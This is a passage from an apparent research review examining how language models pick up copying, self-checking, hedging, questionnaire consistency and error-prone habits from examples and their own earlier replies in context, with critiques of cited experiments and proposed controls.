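The experiment also shows which parts of the prompt produced the copied answer. When Yang and colleagues deleted the two lines containing the nearest example, the correct answer became about 27 times more probable relative to the copied one in Pythia 2.8B. Deleting two unrelated lines made almost no difference. Showing transmission requires a well-matched comparison like this one, and in this model the copying clearly came from the demonstration.

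They also prevented models from using particular words while computing the answer. Qwen3 8B normally rated the correct answer about 7,000 times as probable as the copied one. When it could not use the word for the requested number ("many" in the prompt above), the copied answer became more than four times as probable as the correct one. The model evidently still tended to copy, and the request had been overriding that tendency.

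### The order in which the abilities appear

Developers of some open models publish copies saved at intervals during training. Yang and colleagues used these copies to trace how OLMo-2-7B moved from copying to applying the rule. The figures below show how much text, in tokens, the model had been trained on when it passed a set threshold.

| Ability | Training text |
|---|---|
| Repeats the new word from the question | 11 billion |
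| Gives the right ending for a word like "big" | 76 billion |
| Writes combinations that appear in the prompt | 224 billion |
| Gives the right ending for a word like "many" | 338 billion |
| Depends more on the requested word than on the nearest example | 336 to 630 billion |
| Picks the missing combination from four options more often than chance | about 1.5 trillion |
| Writes the missing combination unaided in 15% of cases | about 3.6 trillion |

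During a long stretch of training, the model had learned all the endings and its answers depended mainly on the right word, but it still couldn't combine the endings reliably. A test that counted only correct answers would have shown no progress in that period.

The Pythia models were trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than OLMo-2-7B had been trained on when it switched from copying the nearest example to giving the requested word. This may partly explain why the Pythia models copy, but it can't be the full explanation, because OLMoE never made the switch in 5 trillion tokens.

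The order varied between experiments. Two other models, OLMo-3-7B and Comma, showed the same shift in dependence well before accuracy rose. In an older model, OLMo-7B-0424, the balance fluctuated and settled only after accuracy had improved. When Yang and colleagues used short codes in place of word endings, OLMo-2-7B could write missing combinations before it reliably wrote those in the prompt. When they trained a Pythia model directly on the task, both changes came within the first 20 steps.

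Training could also improve one use of the prompt without improving another. Yang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on short exercises that defined a term or rule and then asked a question that could only be answered from that definition. On three classification datasets, the model became better at following labels whose meanings had been swapped, and it gained 3.7 to 17.6 points when the labels were made-up words. Its answers in the invented languages didn't improve. But when documents resembling the language test made up 3% of the training text, P(copy) on that test fell from 0.82 to nearly zero within 50 million tokens.

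A model that writes "vost-an-ish" has done more than repeat text, because the word appears nowhere in the prompt. It may only have applied a rule from the context, or it may also have inferred that the user wanted the rule applied. The prompts in this experiment provide no way to tell which.

### A list of examples as a request

A list of input-output pairs that stops after the last input is close to a request for the missing output. A base model supplies it because that is how such text continues. A post-trained model has a further reason to supply it, since a user who sends such a list almost certainly wants it completed. Success at completing these lists therefore doesn't show that a habit that happens to occur in a conversation will spread to later replies.

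There is evidence that the layout of examples accounts for much of their effect. One of the models that Min and colleagues tested had been specially trained to learn from examples. On classification tasks, it kept 95% of the benefit when they gave it random sentences with random labels, as long as these came in pairs and the labels belonged to the right set. Such examples show almost nothing except the form of a reply.

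A base model given a request might add more requests of the same kind, but very little post-training is needed to make it answer instead. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, trained Llama 2 7B on about a thousand good replies without showing it the requests. When another model judged the answers, this model's beat those of a normally trained version 43% of the time, while the base model's did so only 2.4% of the time. The base model must already have had the ability to match replies to requests.

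### How to separate a habit from an inferred request

A better test would place the demonstration inside an ordinary conversation. Suppose a user asks ten questions about history, and every recorded reply ends by recommending a book. The next question comes without labels or any other sign that the earlier replies were examples. One control would use the same replies without the recommendations. A second would keep the recommendations but present the ten questions and replies as a list of pairs. If the model recommended books only after the list, the list format would have served as the instruction. If it recommended them equally often after the ordinary conversation, the list format would not have been necessary.

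Even then, the model might have inferred that the user likes recommendations, since the user received ten without complaint. Testing the model on two new tasks, such as explaining volcanoes and writing a birthday poem, can help separate the two explanations. A user who wants books about history might also want one about volcanoes, but probably doesn't want one recommended at the end of a birthday poem. If the model recommends a book only after the explanation, it is behaving as if it had inferred what the user wants. If it also recommends one after the poem, simple continuation is the better explanation.

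Hewitt and colleagues trained models only to write poems, but the models still gave ordinary answers to requests that did not resemble a request for a poem. A habit shown in the context may be similarly limited to one kind of task, but this result is weak evidence for that because training, unlike context, changes a model's weights.

The experimenter can also ask the model what it thinks the user wants. The question should go to a separate copy of the conversation, because an answer in the original would become part of the context and could cause the behaviour. The question should also be neutral about whether there was an instruction. Honovich and colleagues told their models that there had been one, which could lead a model to invent it. If a model kept recommending books in conversations where it didn't report that the user wanted recommendations, that would be evidence that it hadn't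 inferred an instruction. The evidence wouldn't be conclusive, because a model may follow a rule that it can't state.

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, found that a model can follow a rule from examples and still fail to state it. They showed models strings of five words labelled "True" or "False" according to a simple rule, such as whether the string contained the word "lizard". The models had to label new strings and, separately, state the rule. For the three rules that it followed best, GPT-3 labelled about 90% of strings correctly, even when the strings had been altered so that a model using a different rule would get them wrong. It stated the rule correctly in 7% of cases, compared with 72% for GPT-4. After further training, GPT-3 followed ten of the rules with more than 90% accuracy but did not state any of them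 correctly in 200 attempts.

A correct statement of the rule also does not prove that the rule caused the output. Sherburn and colleagues point out that a model might label a string "True" if it contained either "lizard" or some made-up word that never appeared in the test. Its answers would then match the stated rule every time, even though it used a different one. The model can also work out the statement separately, by going back to the examples when asked for the rule. A person could state the same rule after reading the same examples, and that statement would not have caused the model's answers.

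To establish that an inferred instruction causes the behaviour, an experimenter would have to interfere with that instruction inside the model and see whether the behaviour disappeared. Work by Davidson and colleagues offers a possible starting point. They used function vectors to show that examples and instructions mostly rely on different attention heads. They then built vectors for examples from the heads that mattered most for instructions, and vice versa. This swap generally reduced accuracy less for the example vectors than for the instruction vectors. Some of the heads used for written instructions therefore also carry information about tasks shown by example. Disabling those heads during an ordinary conversation would show whether a habit depends on them.

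## Self-checking and balanced answers shown in examples

A reader can learn from a worked solution both how to solve the problem and how carefully to work. A language model given worked solutions as examples might pick up the method, the careful way of working, or only the phrases that go with careful work, such as "let me check".

### Verification and backtracking

In the number puzzle Countdown, a player combines given numbers with the four basic operations to reach a target. If the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32, a solution might run as follows:

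1. 30 + 4 = 34, and 34 − 3 = 31.
2. The target is 32, so this is one too low.
3. Starting with 30 + 4 doesn't work, so I'll start with 30 − 25 instead.
4. 30 − 25 = 5, 5 + 3 = 8, and 8 × 4 = 32.
5. That is the target, and it uses each number once.

Lines 2 and 5 are verification, because they compare a result with what the puzzle requires. Line 3 is backtracking, because the solver gives up an approach and returns to an earlier point. The labelling instructions in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) make the same distinction. They describe verification as pausing to double-check without yet abandoning the current path, and backtracking as rejecting that path. Line 5 shows that a check need not lead to a change.

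The number of checks in this solution depends on how a check is defined. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, had a language model count them, and gave it "This sequence results in 1, which is not equal to 22" as an example of verification. Lines 2 and 5 both count by that standard. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which a step is a reflection only if it explicitly refers to the model's own reasoning, as in "I may have made a mistake". Neither line would qualify, though line 3 might. The judge model in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) counts both explicit words such as "recheck" and unannounced returns to an earlier step, but records only whether an answer contains any self-reflection. A search for fixed phrases such as "wait" or "let me verify" would find nothing in this solution.

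### Training a model to check

Gandhi and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. They trained two base models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, this way on Countdown for 250 steps each. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

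To find out why, they had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the solutions and count four behaviours: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting (choosing an intermediate target) and backward chaining (working back from the goal, for example by noticing that 32 is 8 × 4). Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen did all four more often than Llama. Its score then rose along with its rates of verification and backtracking. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters generally had higher rates than the small one but still rarely backtracked.

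These were only correlations, so Gandhi and colleagues gave Llama the habits beforehand and then repeated the reinforcement learning. They call this step priming. It had nothing to do with the priming of sentence structures, and worked like this:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, solved 1,200 Countdown puzzles under instructions to use certain behaviours and no others. One set of solutions used all four behaviours, one used only backtracking, and three combined backtracking with one other behaviour.
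2. Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1,000 solutions from one set, which means that they trained it further on those texts.
3. They made two control sets. In one, the reasoning was empty. In the other, it consisted of placeholder tokens and was as long as the reasoning in the set with all four behaviours.
4. They made one more set in which the solutions showed all four behaviours but every answer was wrong.

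After fine-tuning on solutions with backtracking, Llama improved substantially under reinforcement learning and matched Qwen. After fine-tuning on either control set, its score stayed at about 30% to 35%, so longer reasoning alone was not enough. Wrong solutions with backtracking worked as well as correct ones. This may be because reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers far more than wrong ones, so it could train away the wrong answers but could strengthen checking only in a model that already did some.

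The model was trained on these solutions, so they changed its weights and were no longer in its context when it worked on new puzzles. The experiment shows that a model can acquire the habit of checking separately from correct answers, but not that the habit passes through context. The comparison involving the wrong solutions was also based on the model's scores and answer lengths after reinforcement learning, which don't measure how often it checked.

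The experiment also shows a problem with counting self-checks by their wording. Early in training, Qwen wrote comments on its results, such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried combinations without comment until it reached the target. It must still have been using the target to determine when to stop, but a count based on its words would show a decline in checking.

### Fewer checks after five worked solutions

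In *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) put worked solutions into the context of reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought before answering. Five of the seven models were small ones that the company DeepSeek had trained on the output of its large reasoning model, R1. Each model received mathematics problems in three conditions: the question alone, the question after five worked solutions, and the question followed by "Let's think step by step" as the opening words of the answer.

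They counted reflections by searching the model's reasoning for 19 phrases, including "wait", "hold on" and "let me double-check". These are the averages per problem for four of the DeepSeek models on AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition:

| Parameters | Question alone | Five worked solutions | "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 838.2 | 90.3 | 18.1 |
| 7 billion | 435.1 | 167.8 | 6.2 |
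| 14 billion | 529.0 | 63.8 | 8.8 |
| 32 billion | 414.2 | 2.6 | 7.8 |

The sample solutions that Ge and colleagues print from their examples contain no checks. One subtracts 15 from 21 to find how many trees a group of workers planted, then states the answer. The models checked their work less after reading the examples. If a habit can carry over from the context, its absence should be able to carry over too. Ge and colleagues attribute the typical length of the models' answers after examples to imitation.

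However, the phrase "Let's think step by step" reduced reflections about as much without any example, and in three of these four models it reduced them more. Most of the drop can therefore be explained without imitation of the examples. On MATH, an easier set of problems, the examples reduced reflections more than the phrase did in these models. In the model with 7 billion parameters, for instance, reflections fell from 14.2 to 2.0 with the examples and to 4.7 with the phrase. Imitation might explain that difference, but the sample solution for MATH also begins with "Let's think step by step", so the two conditions were not fully separate.

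The reflection counts for prompts containing only the question are also suspiciously high. Ge and colleagues call hundreds of reflections per problem unreasonable and blame the models' training, but their set-up may have contributed. The software always picked the most probable token, which can get a model stuck in a loop, and it allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so an average of 414.2 reflections per problem is about 12,400 in total. A few answers that repeated "wait" until they reached the limit could account for most of them.

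The accuracy results also support this. In this experiment, the model with 7 billion parameters solved 6.7% of the AIME 2024 problems from the question alone. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same model solved 42% of the AIME 2025 problems. A difference in difficulty between the two exams is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The prompt that Ge and colleagues print for these models marks the parts only with the words "Question:" and "Answer:". If the models needed the markers they were trained with, the five examples may have helped mainly by showing what kind of text should follow.

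The remaining DeepSeek model, with 8 billion parameters, is based on Llama, and its prompts used the labels "User:" and "Assistant:". It solved 36.7% of the AIME 2024 problems from the question alone, with only 59.9 reflections per problem. Five examples of unchecked solutions lowered the count slightly, to 49.2. On AMC 2023, another competition, they raised it by 46%, to 60.6. The examples therefore had no consistent effect on the amount of checking in the only DeepSeek model that did reasonably well on AIME without them. This gives reason to doubt the large reductions but doesn't refute them, because this model also differs from the others in its origin.

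The 32-billion-parameter model solved 10% of the AIME 2024 problems without examples, 56.7% after one example and 43.3% after five. This pattern is easier to explain if the model learned the answer format from the examples than if it adopted their way of working. One example is enough to show the format. If the model had adopted a way of working, more examples would probably have increased the gain, or at least not reduced it.

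### Longer answers contain more checks

Ge and colleagues counted reflections per answer and did not adjust for length. Longer answers contain more checks even when the habit is no stronger. Suppose that a model has a 5% chance of checking after each step of a solution. The chance that a solution of n steps contains at least one check is then

P(at least one check) = 1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

If a model has an independent 5% chance of checking its work at each step, about 40% of 10-step solutions and 64% of 20-step solutions will contain a check. So if one set of examples leads to solutions twice as long, a researcher who counts answers with a check will find a large increase, even though the chance of a check at each step hasn't changed.

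Ge and colleagues print shortened versions of two answers from the 32-billion-parameter model to the same problem. Without examples, the full answer was 1,088 tokens long, and the printed version contains seven of the phrases they searched for. After five examples, the full answer was 420 tokens long, and the printed version contains two. The count fell by 71%, but the rate per 1,000 tokens fell by only 26%, from about 6.4 to 4.8, so most of the apparent drop in checking here comes from the answer being shorter. This is a single problem, and the omitted text may contain more of the phrases.

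It is better to make the examples with and without checks equally long, as with the invented transcripts earlier. Dividing by length is not enough, because checks themselves make an answer longer. Gandhi and colleagues used placeholder tokens to match lengths in training, though ordinary prose would be a more natural filler in a prompt.

### Saying "let me check" and catching an error

Both answers respond to a problem that asks for the sum of a set of numbers. The correct answer is 55. Without examples, the model reached 55, then wrote "Wait" and said the answer should be 2024. After another "let me double-check" it returned to 55, then questioned that result three more times. One of its apparent checks therefore introduced an error, and a later one removed it.

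After the examples, the model wrote "Wait, let's check" and did check its answer, adding up seven powers of two to confirm that they made 2024, as the problem required. It had also written "Wait, let's compute 2024 in binary", which only introduced the next calculation. A search for "wait" counts both, but it would miss "let me check once more", which appears in the longer answer, because that phrase was not on the list of search terms.

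*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared correct and incorrect chains of thought on mathematics and science questions, using keywords to count how often the models backtracked. The correct chains contained less backtracking for every model and question set. Hard problems probably lead to both more errors and more second thoughts, so the result doesn't mean that checking causes errors. But it does mean that a model could pick up frequent checking from examples without its answers becoming more reliable.

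Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*. They studied problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could solve only after reinforcement learning, and estimated that verification, backtracking and other kinds of spontaneous self-reflection contributed very little to its success.

They then took the training questions that the model had failed on all four attempts, about 29% of them, and had it revise its solutions. When the prompt said only that the solution was incorrect, the model solved 7% of these questions. When the prompt included a step-by-step critique of the solution, it solved 55%. The detail in the critique evidently mattered far more than being told to look again. This suggests that a demonstration of checking would need to examine the solution in detail, although it doesn't show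 whether a model checks because it has seen checking. An example in which the solver writes "let me check" and confirms the result contains little that could help a model find an error.

An experimenter can test whether checking works by giving the model unfinished solutions to continue, some with a planted error, and measuring how often it corrects the error and how often it wrongly changes a correct step. If examples with checks raise the first rate without changing the second, the model has picked up a useful behaviour. It has copied only the phrase if the examples just make it write "let me check" more often.

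### Long solutions from a stronger model

Ge and colleagues used short sample solutions, while Wang and colleagues used long ones that DeepSeek-R1 had written for other problems. For each new question, their software searched a collection of about 114,000 questions and solutions and placed the most similar ones before the new question. They tested five reasoning models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families on AIME 2025 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions.

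The examples lowered accuracy in every model on both tests. One example reduced it by roughly 6% to 16% on AIME and by 1% to 5% on GPQA. Three examples reduced it by up to 35% on AIME and by 4% to 8% on GPQA. Accuracy fell even in the DeepSeek models, which DeepSeek had trained on solutions written by R1 in a style similar to that of the examples.

Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to two faults. The first is that the model copied steps from an example because the problems looked alike. In the case they give, both problems involved the digits from 1 to 8. The example split the digits into two groups, each adding up to around 18. The new problem was about divisibility by 22, and the model concluded that the digits in the odd positions and those in the even positions each added up to 18.

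This case is weaker than it looks, because the conclusion is correct if the number uses each digit from 1 to 8 once. The digits add up to 36, and the number is divisible by 11 only if the two sums differ by a multiple of 11. Both sums must be 18, because a difference of 11 would require fractions and a difference of 22 would require four digits that add up to 29, but the largest four add up to only 26. The model may well have copied the step without a reason, and it still had to make sure that the last digit was even, but the copied step was not a mistake.

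In the second, clearer case, the example listed all pairs of neighbouring items to rule out forbidden combinations. In the new problem, no occupied chair in a row of 16 could have occupied chairs on both sides. The model could have solved this the same way, by listing the neighbouring chairs and ruling out every group of three in a row. Instead, it skipped the list and ruled out any two neighbours, a stricter condition than the problem stated. It kept something close to the example's rule but missed the strategy.

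To deal with both faults, Wang and colleagues had the model turn each example into advice. The model compared the example's question with the new one, wrote down which techniques carried over, and then solved the new question without seeing the example's solution. Accuracy on AIME rose above the level without examples for all three reasoning models in this test, for instance from 42% to 48% for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. It seems a model can sometimes extract a strategy from an example when prompted to, even if it fails to use that strategy when given only the example.

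The extra computation accounts for much of this gain. Solving the question three times and taking the most common answer gave 46.7% for the same model. The results are averages of five runs of 30 problems each, so the difference between 46.7% and 48% is two answers out of 150. On GPQA, the two methods were within 0.2 points of each other for all three models.

These results concern problem-solving strategies, which have to fit the problem. Comparing the result with what the question asks for applies to almost any problem, so this kind of check might transfer where a more specific method doesn't. The accuracy scores can't show whether it did, because a model could have checked more often after reading R1's solutions and still made more mistakes. Reasoning models are also poor subjects for this question, because they already check so much that examples full of checks can raise the rate only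 a little.

In the comparison with no examples, length alone might have lowered accuracy, because a long solution adds thousands of tokens to the context. To isolate the effect of the checks, one could compare R1's solutions with versions that have neutral text in place of the checks. A third version could contain empty checks, such as "Let me check. Yes, that is right." If only the real checks helped the model catch planted errors in a different kind of problem, such as a travel timetable after algebra examples, the model would have learned more than the wording. Adding wrong solutions that contain real checks would test whether checking habits can help without correct answers in context, as Gandhi and colleagues found in training. Min and colleagues' results with random labels suggest that wrong answers in examples need not do much harm.

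### Balanced and hedged answers

A balanced answer gives reasons on more than one side, and a hedged answer includes a warning that it may be wrong. An experiment should score these separately, although people often treat them as one habit. A reply can set out both sides of a dispute and then reach a firm conclusion, or give only one side and express uncertainty.

A direct test of balance would use a conversation in which a user asks several contested questions, such as whether schools should require uniforms or a city should ban cars from its centre. Every recorded reply would give both sides in one version and argue for only one side in the other, with replies of equal length in both. The user would then ask about something new. Chatbots already give both sides of many political questions, so the new topic should be one where they do so only some of the time, such as which of two cheap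 laptops to buy.

As with the book recommendations, a question that doesn't call for the habit would help to tell the explanations apart. If the model wrote "on the one hand" before answering that the Earth orbits the Sun, it would be copying a phrase.

With hedges, the difference between a phrase and a useful habit can be stated as a formula:

usefulness of hedging = P(hedge | answer is wrong) − P(hedge | answer is right)

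Suppose a model hedges in 20% of its replies, whether they are right or wrong, and a conversation full of hedges raises this to 60% in both cases. The model has carried on the hedging, but a reader still can't use it to tell which answers to doubt. If the rate rises to 60% for wrong answers and stays at 20% for right ones, the conversation has led the model to hedge more where doubt is justified.

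### Questionnaire answers as unstated examples

Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) come close to such a test in *CAPE*. They gave seven models a 120-item personality questionnaire, with items such as "You love to daydream". For each item, a model chose one of five options, from "(A) Very Accurate" through "(C) Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate" to "(E) Very Inaccurate". Researchers usually put each item in a new conversation. Sandhan and colleagues also ran the whole questionnaire as one conversation, so all earlier items and answers stayed in the context. Nobody told the model to be consistent, so its own earlier answers were unstated examples of how to reply.

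They ran each questionnaire three times and changed something between runs: the wording or order of the options, the instruction, the wording of the items, or the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. Then they measured how many items received the same score in all three runs. These are some of the results:

| Model | Changed between runs | Items asked separately | One conversation |
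|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Wording of options | 11.7% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Order of options | 45.0% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Instruction | 13.3% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Instruction | 52.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Temperature | 40.0% | 24.2% |

A record of earlier answers usually made later ones more consistent. Across seven models and five kinds of change, agreement between runs rose in 26 of 35 cases, fell in eight and stayed the same in one. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier.

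To find out how this works, Sandhan and colleagues varied how many of the most recent question-answer pairs GPT-3.5 Turbo could see, deleting all earlier ones. The more pairs they kept, the closer the sequence of scores came to the sequence from the full conversation. They conclude that the pairs act as examples from which the model learns in context.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a context with more of the original pairs is more like the full conversation and should produce more similar answers, whatever the pairs contribute. When the model sees every earlier pair, the two contexts are identical by construction. A better comparison would keep the number of pairs the same and change the answers in them.

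Another experiment by Sandhan and colleagues did change the answers. The models chose option C, the neutral one, for only two or three of the 120 items. When the researchers rewrote the history so that the model appeared to have chosen C every time, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo chose it about 30 to 35 times, while Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely.

The earlier answers clearly influenced the later ones, but this may not show that balance carries over. Option C was the neutral answer, and the letter C followed every earlier question, so an induction head could predict another C from that pattern alone. Sandhan and colleagues take the smaller shift in the GPT models as a sign of an underlying personality, but it may equally be a sign that these models copy less. Changing the order of the options from item to item would show whether the models copy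 the letter or carry over the meaning of the neutral answer, because that answer would then have a different letter each time. If they still preferred it, they would be carrying over its meaning, but this would not show that they can write a reply that weighs two sides of an argument.

### Steadier answers without a shared trait

Agreement between runs says nothing about what the runs agree on. Take a model that agrees with a certain item with probability p and otherwise disagrees. The chance that three independent runs give the same answer is

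P(same answer three times) = p³ + (1 − p)³

Agreement is 25% if p is 0.5 and 73% if p is either 0.9 or 0.1. A history that makes a model sociable and a history that makes it shy can therefore raise agreement by the same amount. A trait is transmitted only if the answers move in the direction that the earlier answers demonstrated.

The answers changed when the questionnaire became one conversation, with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo shifting furthest from their usual profiles. But the history contained the models' own earlier answers, which nobody had chosen to show a particular trait, so there was no intended trait to compare the shift with. For Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, the profile also depended heavily on the order of the items, especially when all items about one trait were grouped together. A few early answers could then set the pattern for the rest of the group, even if the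 model had inferred nothing about the trait.

Pairs of related items provide a more direct test. Somebody who agrees with "You take charge" should also agree with "You try to lead others", while somebody who agrees with "You distrust people" should disagree with "You trust what people say". Sandhan and colleagues compared the models' answers on 38 pairs with the same meaning and 73 with opposite meanings. The models were consistent on the pairs with the same meaning but often inconsistent on the opposites. A model that tends to repeat its previous answer would produce this result, whereas one that answered as a distrustful person would answer both kinds of pair consistently.

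In another test, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo played 32 fictional characters, including some from the Harry Potter books. Keeping the earlier answers in the context made GPT-3.5 Turbo much more consistent but only slightly more like the characters. The share of identical answers across runs rose from 35% to 51%. The match with human ratings of the characters rose from 67.9 to 68.7, on a scale where random answers scored 67.4, and the average error fell from 6.9 to 6.5, compared with 8.2 for random answers.

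In one model, however, the history made answers less consistent across runs. The full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer in all three runs for 64% of items when it saw them separately, but for only 14% when it saw them in one conversation. Sandhan and colleagues suggest that it inferred from its earlier answers what the user expected, or what most of those answers had in common, and used a different approach each time. They did not test this interpretation. If it is right, a reasoning model can treat its own earlier answers as clues to an unstated request, and the same history can lead to different behaviour in different runs.

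A questionnaire could still test whether a trait carries over. An experimenter would fill one history with a cautious person's answers and another with a reckless person's. Both would mix agreement and disagreement so that each answer letter appeared equally often. The model would then advise a user on a new matter, such as whether to leave a steady job. If it gave more warnings and expressed more doubts after the cautious history, neither a repeated letter nor a general increase in steadiness could explain the difference.

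## A model's own earlier mistakes

Suppose a model keeps a running total over a long conversation and gets one sum wrong. The wrong total stays in the context, and the model may then carry it forward or become more likely to make new mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied the second possibility in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They use the term "self-conditioning" for the effect in which a model makes more errors because its context contains errors that appear to be its own.

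### A running total

Sinha and colleagues gave each model a list of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole-number value from −99 to 99. In every turn, the user sent one word, and the model had to reply with the sum of all values so far, without writing out any reasoning. Models were nearly perfect at looking up a value or adding two numbers when they had to do either task alone. All but the smallest models also got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested had made a mistake in more than half of its conversations within 15 turns.

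A model can fail at long tasks even if its error rate never rises, so these failures alone don't show that mistakes lead to more mistakes. If a model gets each update right with a constant probability p, the chance of n correct updates in a row is pⁿ. With p = 0.99, this falls below one half at turn 69, and with p = 0.95 at turn 14. Testing whether mistakes lead to more mistakes therefore requires measuring the accuracy of each turn separately.

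For this, Sinha and colleagues compared each total with the one the model had stated just before. Here is an invented example with three words:

| Turn | Word and value | True total | Model's total | Model's change | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm, 88 | 88 | 88 | +88 | Right |
| 2 | coach, −31 | 57 | 67 | −21 | Wrong |
| 3 | doubt, −64 | −7 | 3 | −64 | Right |

In turn 2, the model subtracts 21 instead of 31. In turn 3, its total is still 10 too high, but the update is correct, because 67 − 64 = 3. Comparing each total with the true total would count turn 3 and every later turn as mistakes, so the error rate would appear to rise sharply after a single slip. Scoring only the update avoids this, but a model that noticed its slip and wrote the true total, −7, in turn 3 would be marked wrong, because the change from 67 to −7 is −74 rather than −64.

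### Histories with a chosen share of errors

Even by this measure, accuracy fell as the conversations went on. Either the growing length or the growing number of mistakes could be the cause. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with hardcoded turns in the same format and varied the share of wrong totals. They could then compare:

effect of length = accuracy at turn 1 − accuracy at turn 100 after an error-free history

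effect of errors = accuracy at turn 100 after an error-free history − accuracy at turn 100 after a history with errors

The second comparison fits the definition of transmission well because both histories have the same length and format. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at turn 1 even after a perfect history, and it fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues show these results as curves, without exact percentages.

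Larger models stayed accurate over more turns. After an error-free history, three models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy also fell when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues conclude in their text that self-conditioning doesn't decrease with model size, and in a caption that it increases. The stronger claim has less support, because a model that starts near 100% accuracy can lose more than a small one that makes many mistakes even after an error-free history.

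The effect was absent in Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, which did about as well at turn 100 after a history of only wrong totals as after a correct history. This may be because reinforcement learning trains these models to get answers right and not just to continue a text, or because the software removes their reasoning from earlier turns, so they reason afresh each turn. Sinha and colleagues also observed that the reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. That can't be literally true if the scoring was as described, since a model that ignored the last total would have to add up all 100 values again, and its correct sum would then count as a wrong update. Perhaps the models started from the last total without checking whether it was right.

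Gemma 3 models still did worse after histories with errors, even when they reasoned step by step as the prompt told them to. This version of the test is harder to interpret because the experimenters had to invent the faulty reasoning as well as the faulty totals. They couldn't leave the reasoning out, because models that saw earlier replies without it soon stopped writing it themselves, despite the instruction.

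Sinha and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to tell models to check the previous total in every turn and recalculate it if necessary. This helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks filled the context and accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. The other remedy, deleting all but the most recent turns, worked much better. A Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters stayed accurate for longer when less of the history remained. Deleting turns both shortened the context and removed old errors, so the result doesn't show which of the two helped. The method is also possible only in a task like this one, where the last total contains everything the model needs.

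### What a model might infer from wrong totals

An error-filled history could change what a model takes its task to be. The user in these conversations never objects to a wrong total and moves on to the next word, so the model might infer that exact sums aren't wanted. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the model drifts towards a personality that makes errors, which is closer to inferring a kind of speaker than a task. Their experiment rules out a high base rate of errors as the explanation, since the same models make fewer errors after a correct history. Literal copying is also unlikely, because the wrong totals are mostly different numbers.

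A more mundane possibility is that a history full of errors gives the model conflicting evidence about the value of the word in turn 100. The software draws each word at random from the same 100, so the chance that this word has already appeared is 1 − 0.99⁹⁹, or about 63%. If it has, the total will often have changed by the wrong amount the last time. The model would have to subtract one total from the next to use that evidence, which is a lot to expect of a model that answers directly. Still, using a word that hadn't appeared before would rule out this explanation.

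An experimenter could test for an inferred request by telling the model, just before turn 100, that some of its totals were wrong and that the user needs the correct sum. If the errors came from a misunderstanding of the task, they should disappear. A model continuing as a careless speaker would probably still make errors, and it should also make more mistakes on an unrelated question, such as the year of a famous battle. If every wrong update in the history were too high by exactly 10, and the model's next update were too, the model would have picked up a rule.

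### Wrong drafts with a warning

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried such a warning on whole solutions instead of running totals. They gave 11 reasoning models problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, either alone or with one or two wrong draft solutions. The prompt told the model to verify each draft before writing a new solution. The drafts came from the three openly available models that did best on each task, so most models were reading another model's mistakes. Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that these three had answered correctly on some attempts but not others.

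These are some of the results, as the percentage of correct answers. In the Game of 24, a player must make 24 from four numbers. GPQA Diamond is the set of difficult science questions mentioned earlier.

| Model | Game of 24: no draft | One wrong | Two wrong | GPQA: no draft | One wrong | Two wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.3 | 56.9 | 57.1 | 58.2 | 35.7 | 31.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.3 | 41.6 | 39.3 | 47.0 | 16.9 | 13.2 |
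| Nemotron-32B | 79.5 | 56.7 | 51.5 | 66.8 | 49.4 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.5 | 43.4 | 25.5 | 57.6 | 34.2 | 23.3 |

The strongest models' scores fell less. With one wrong draft in its context, GPT-5 scored about 6 points lower on two of four mathematics competitions, and its scores on the other two hardly changed.

There was no control with neutral text of the same length, so some of the loss could come from the longer prompt. Correct drafts generally improved accuracy, but they are a poor control for length because they also contained the answer. The GPQA results are stronger evidence, because GPT-OSS-20B scored well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options after it read a wrong draft. Distraction alone should not push accuracy below chance, so the model was probably adopting wrong answers from the drafts.

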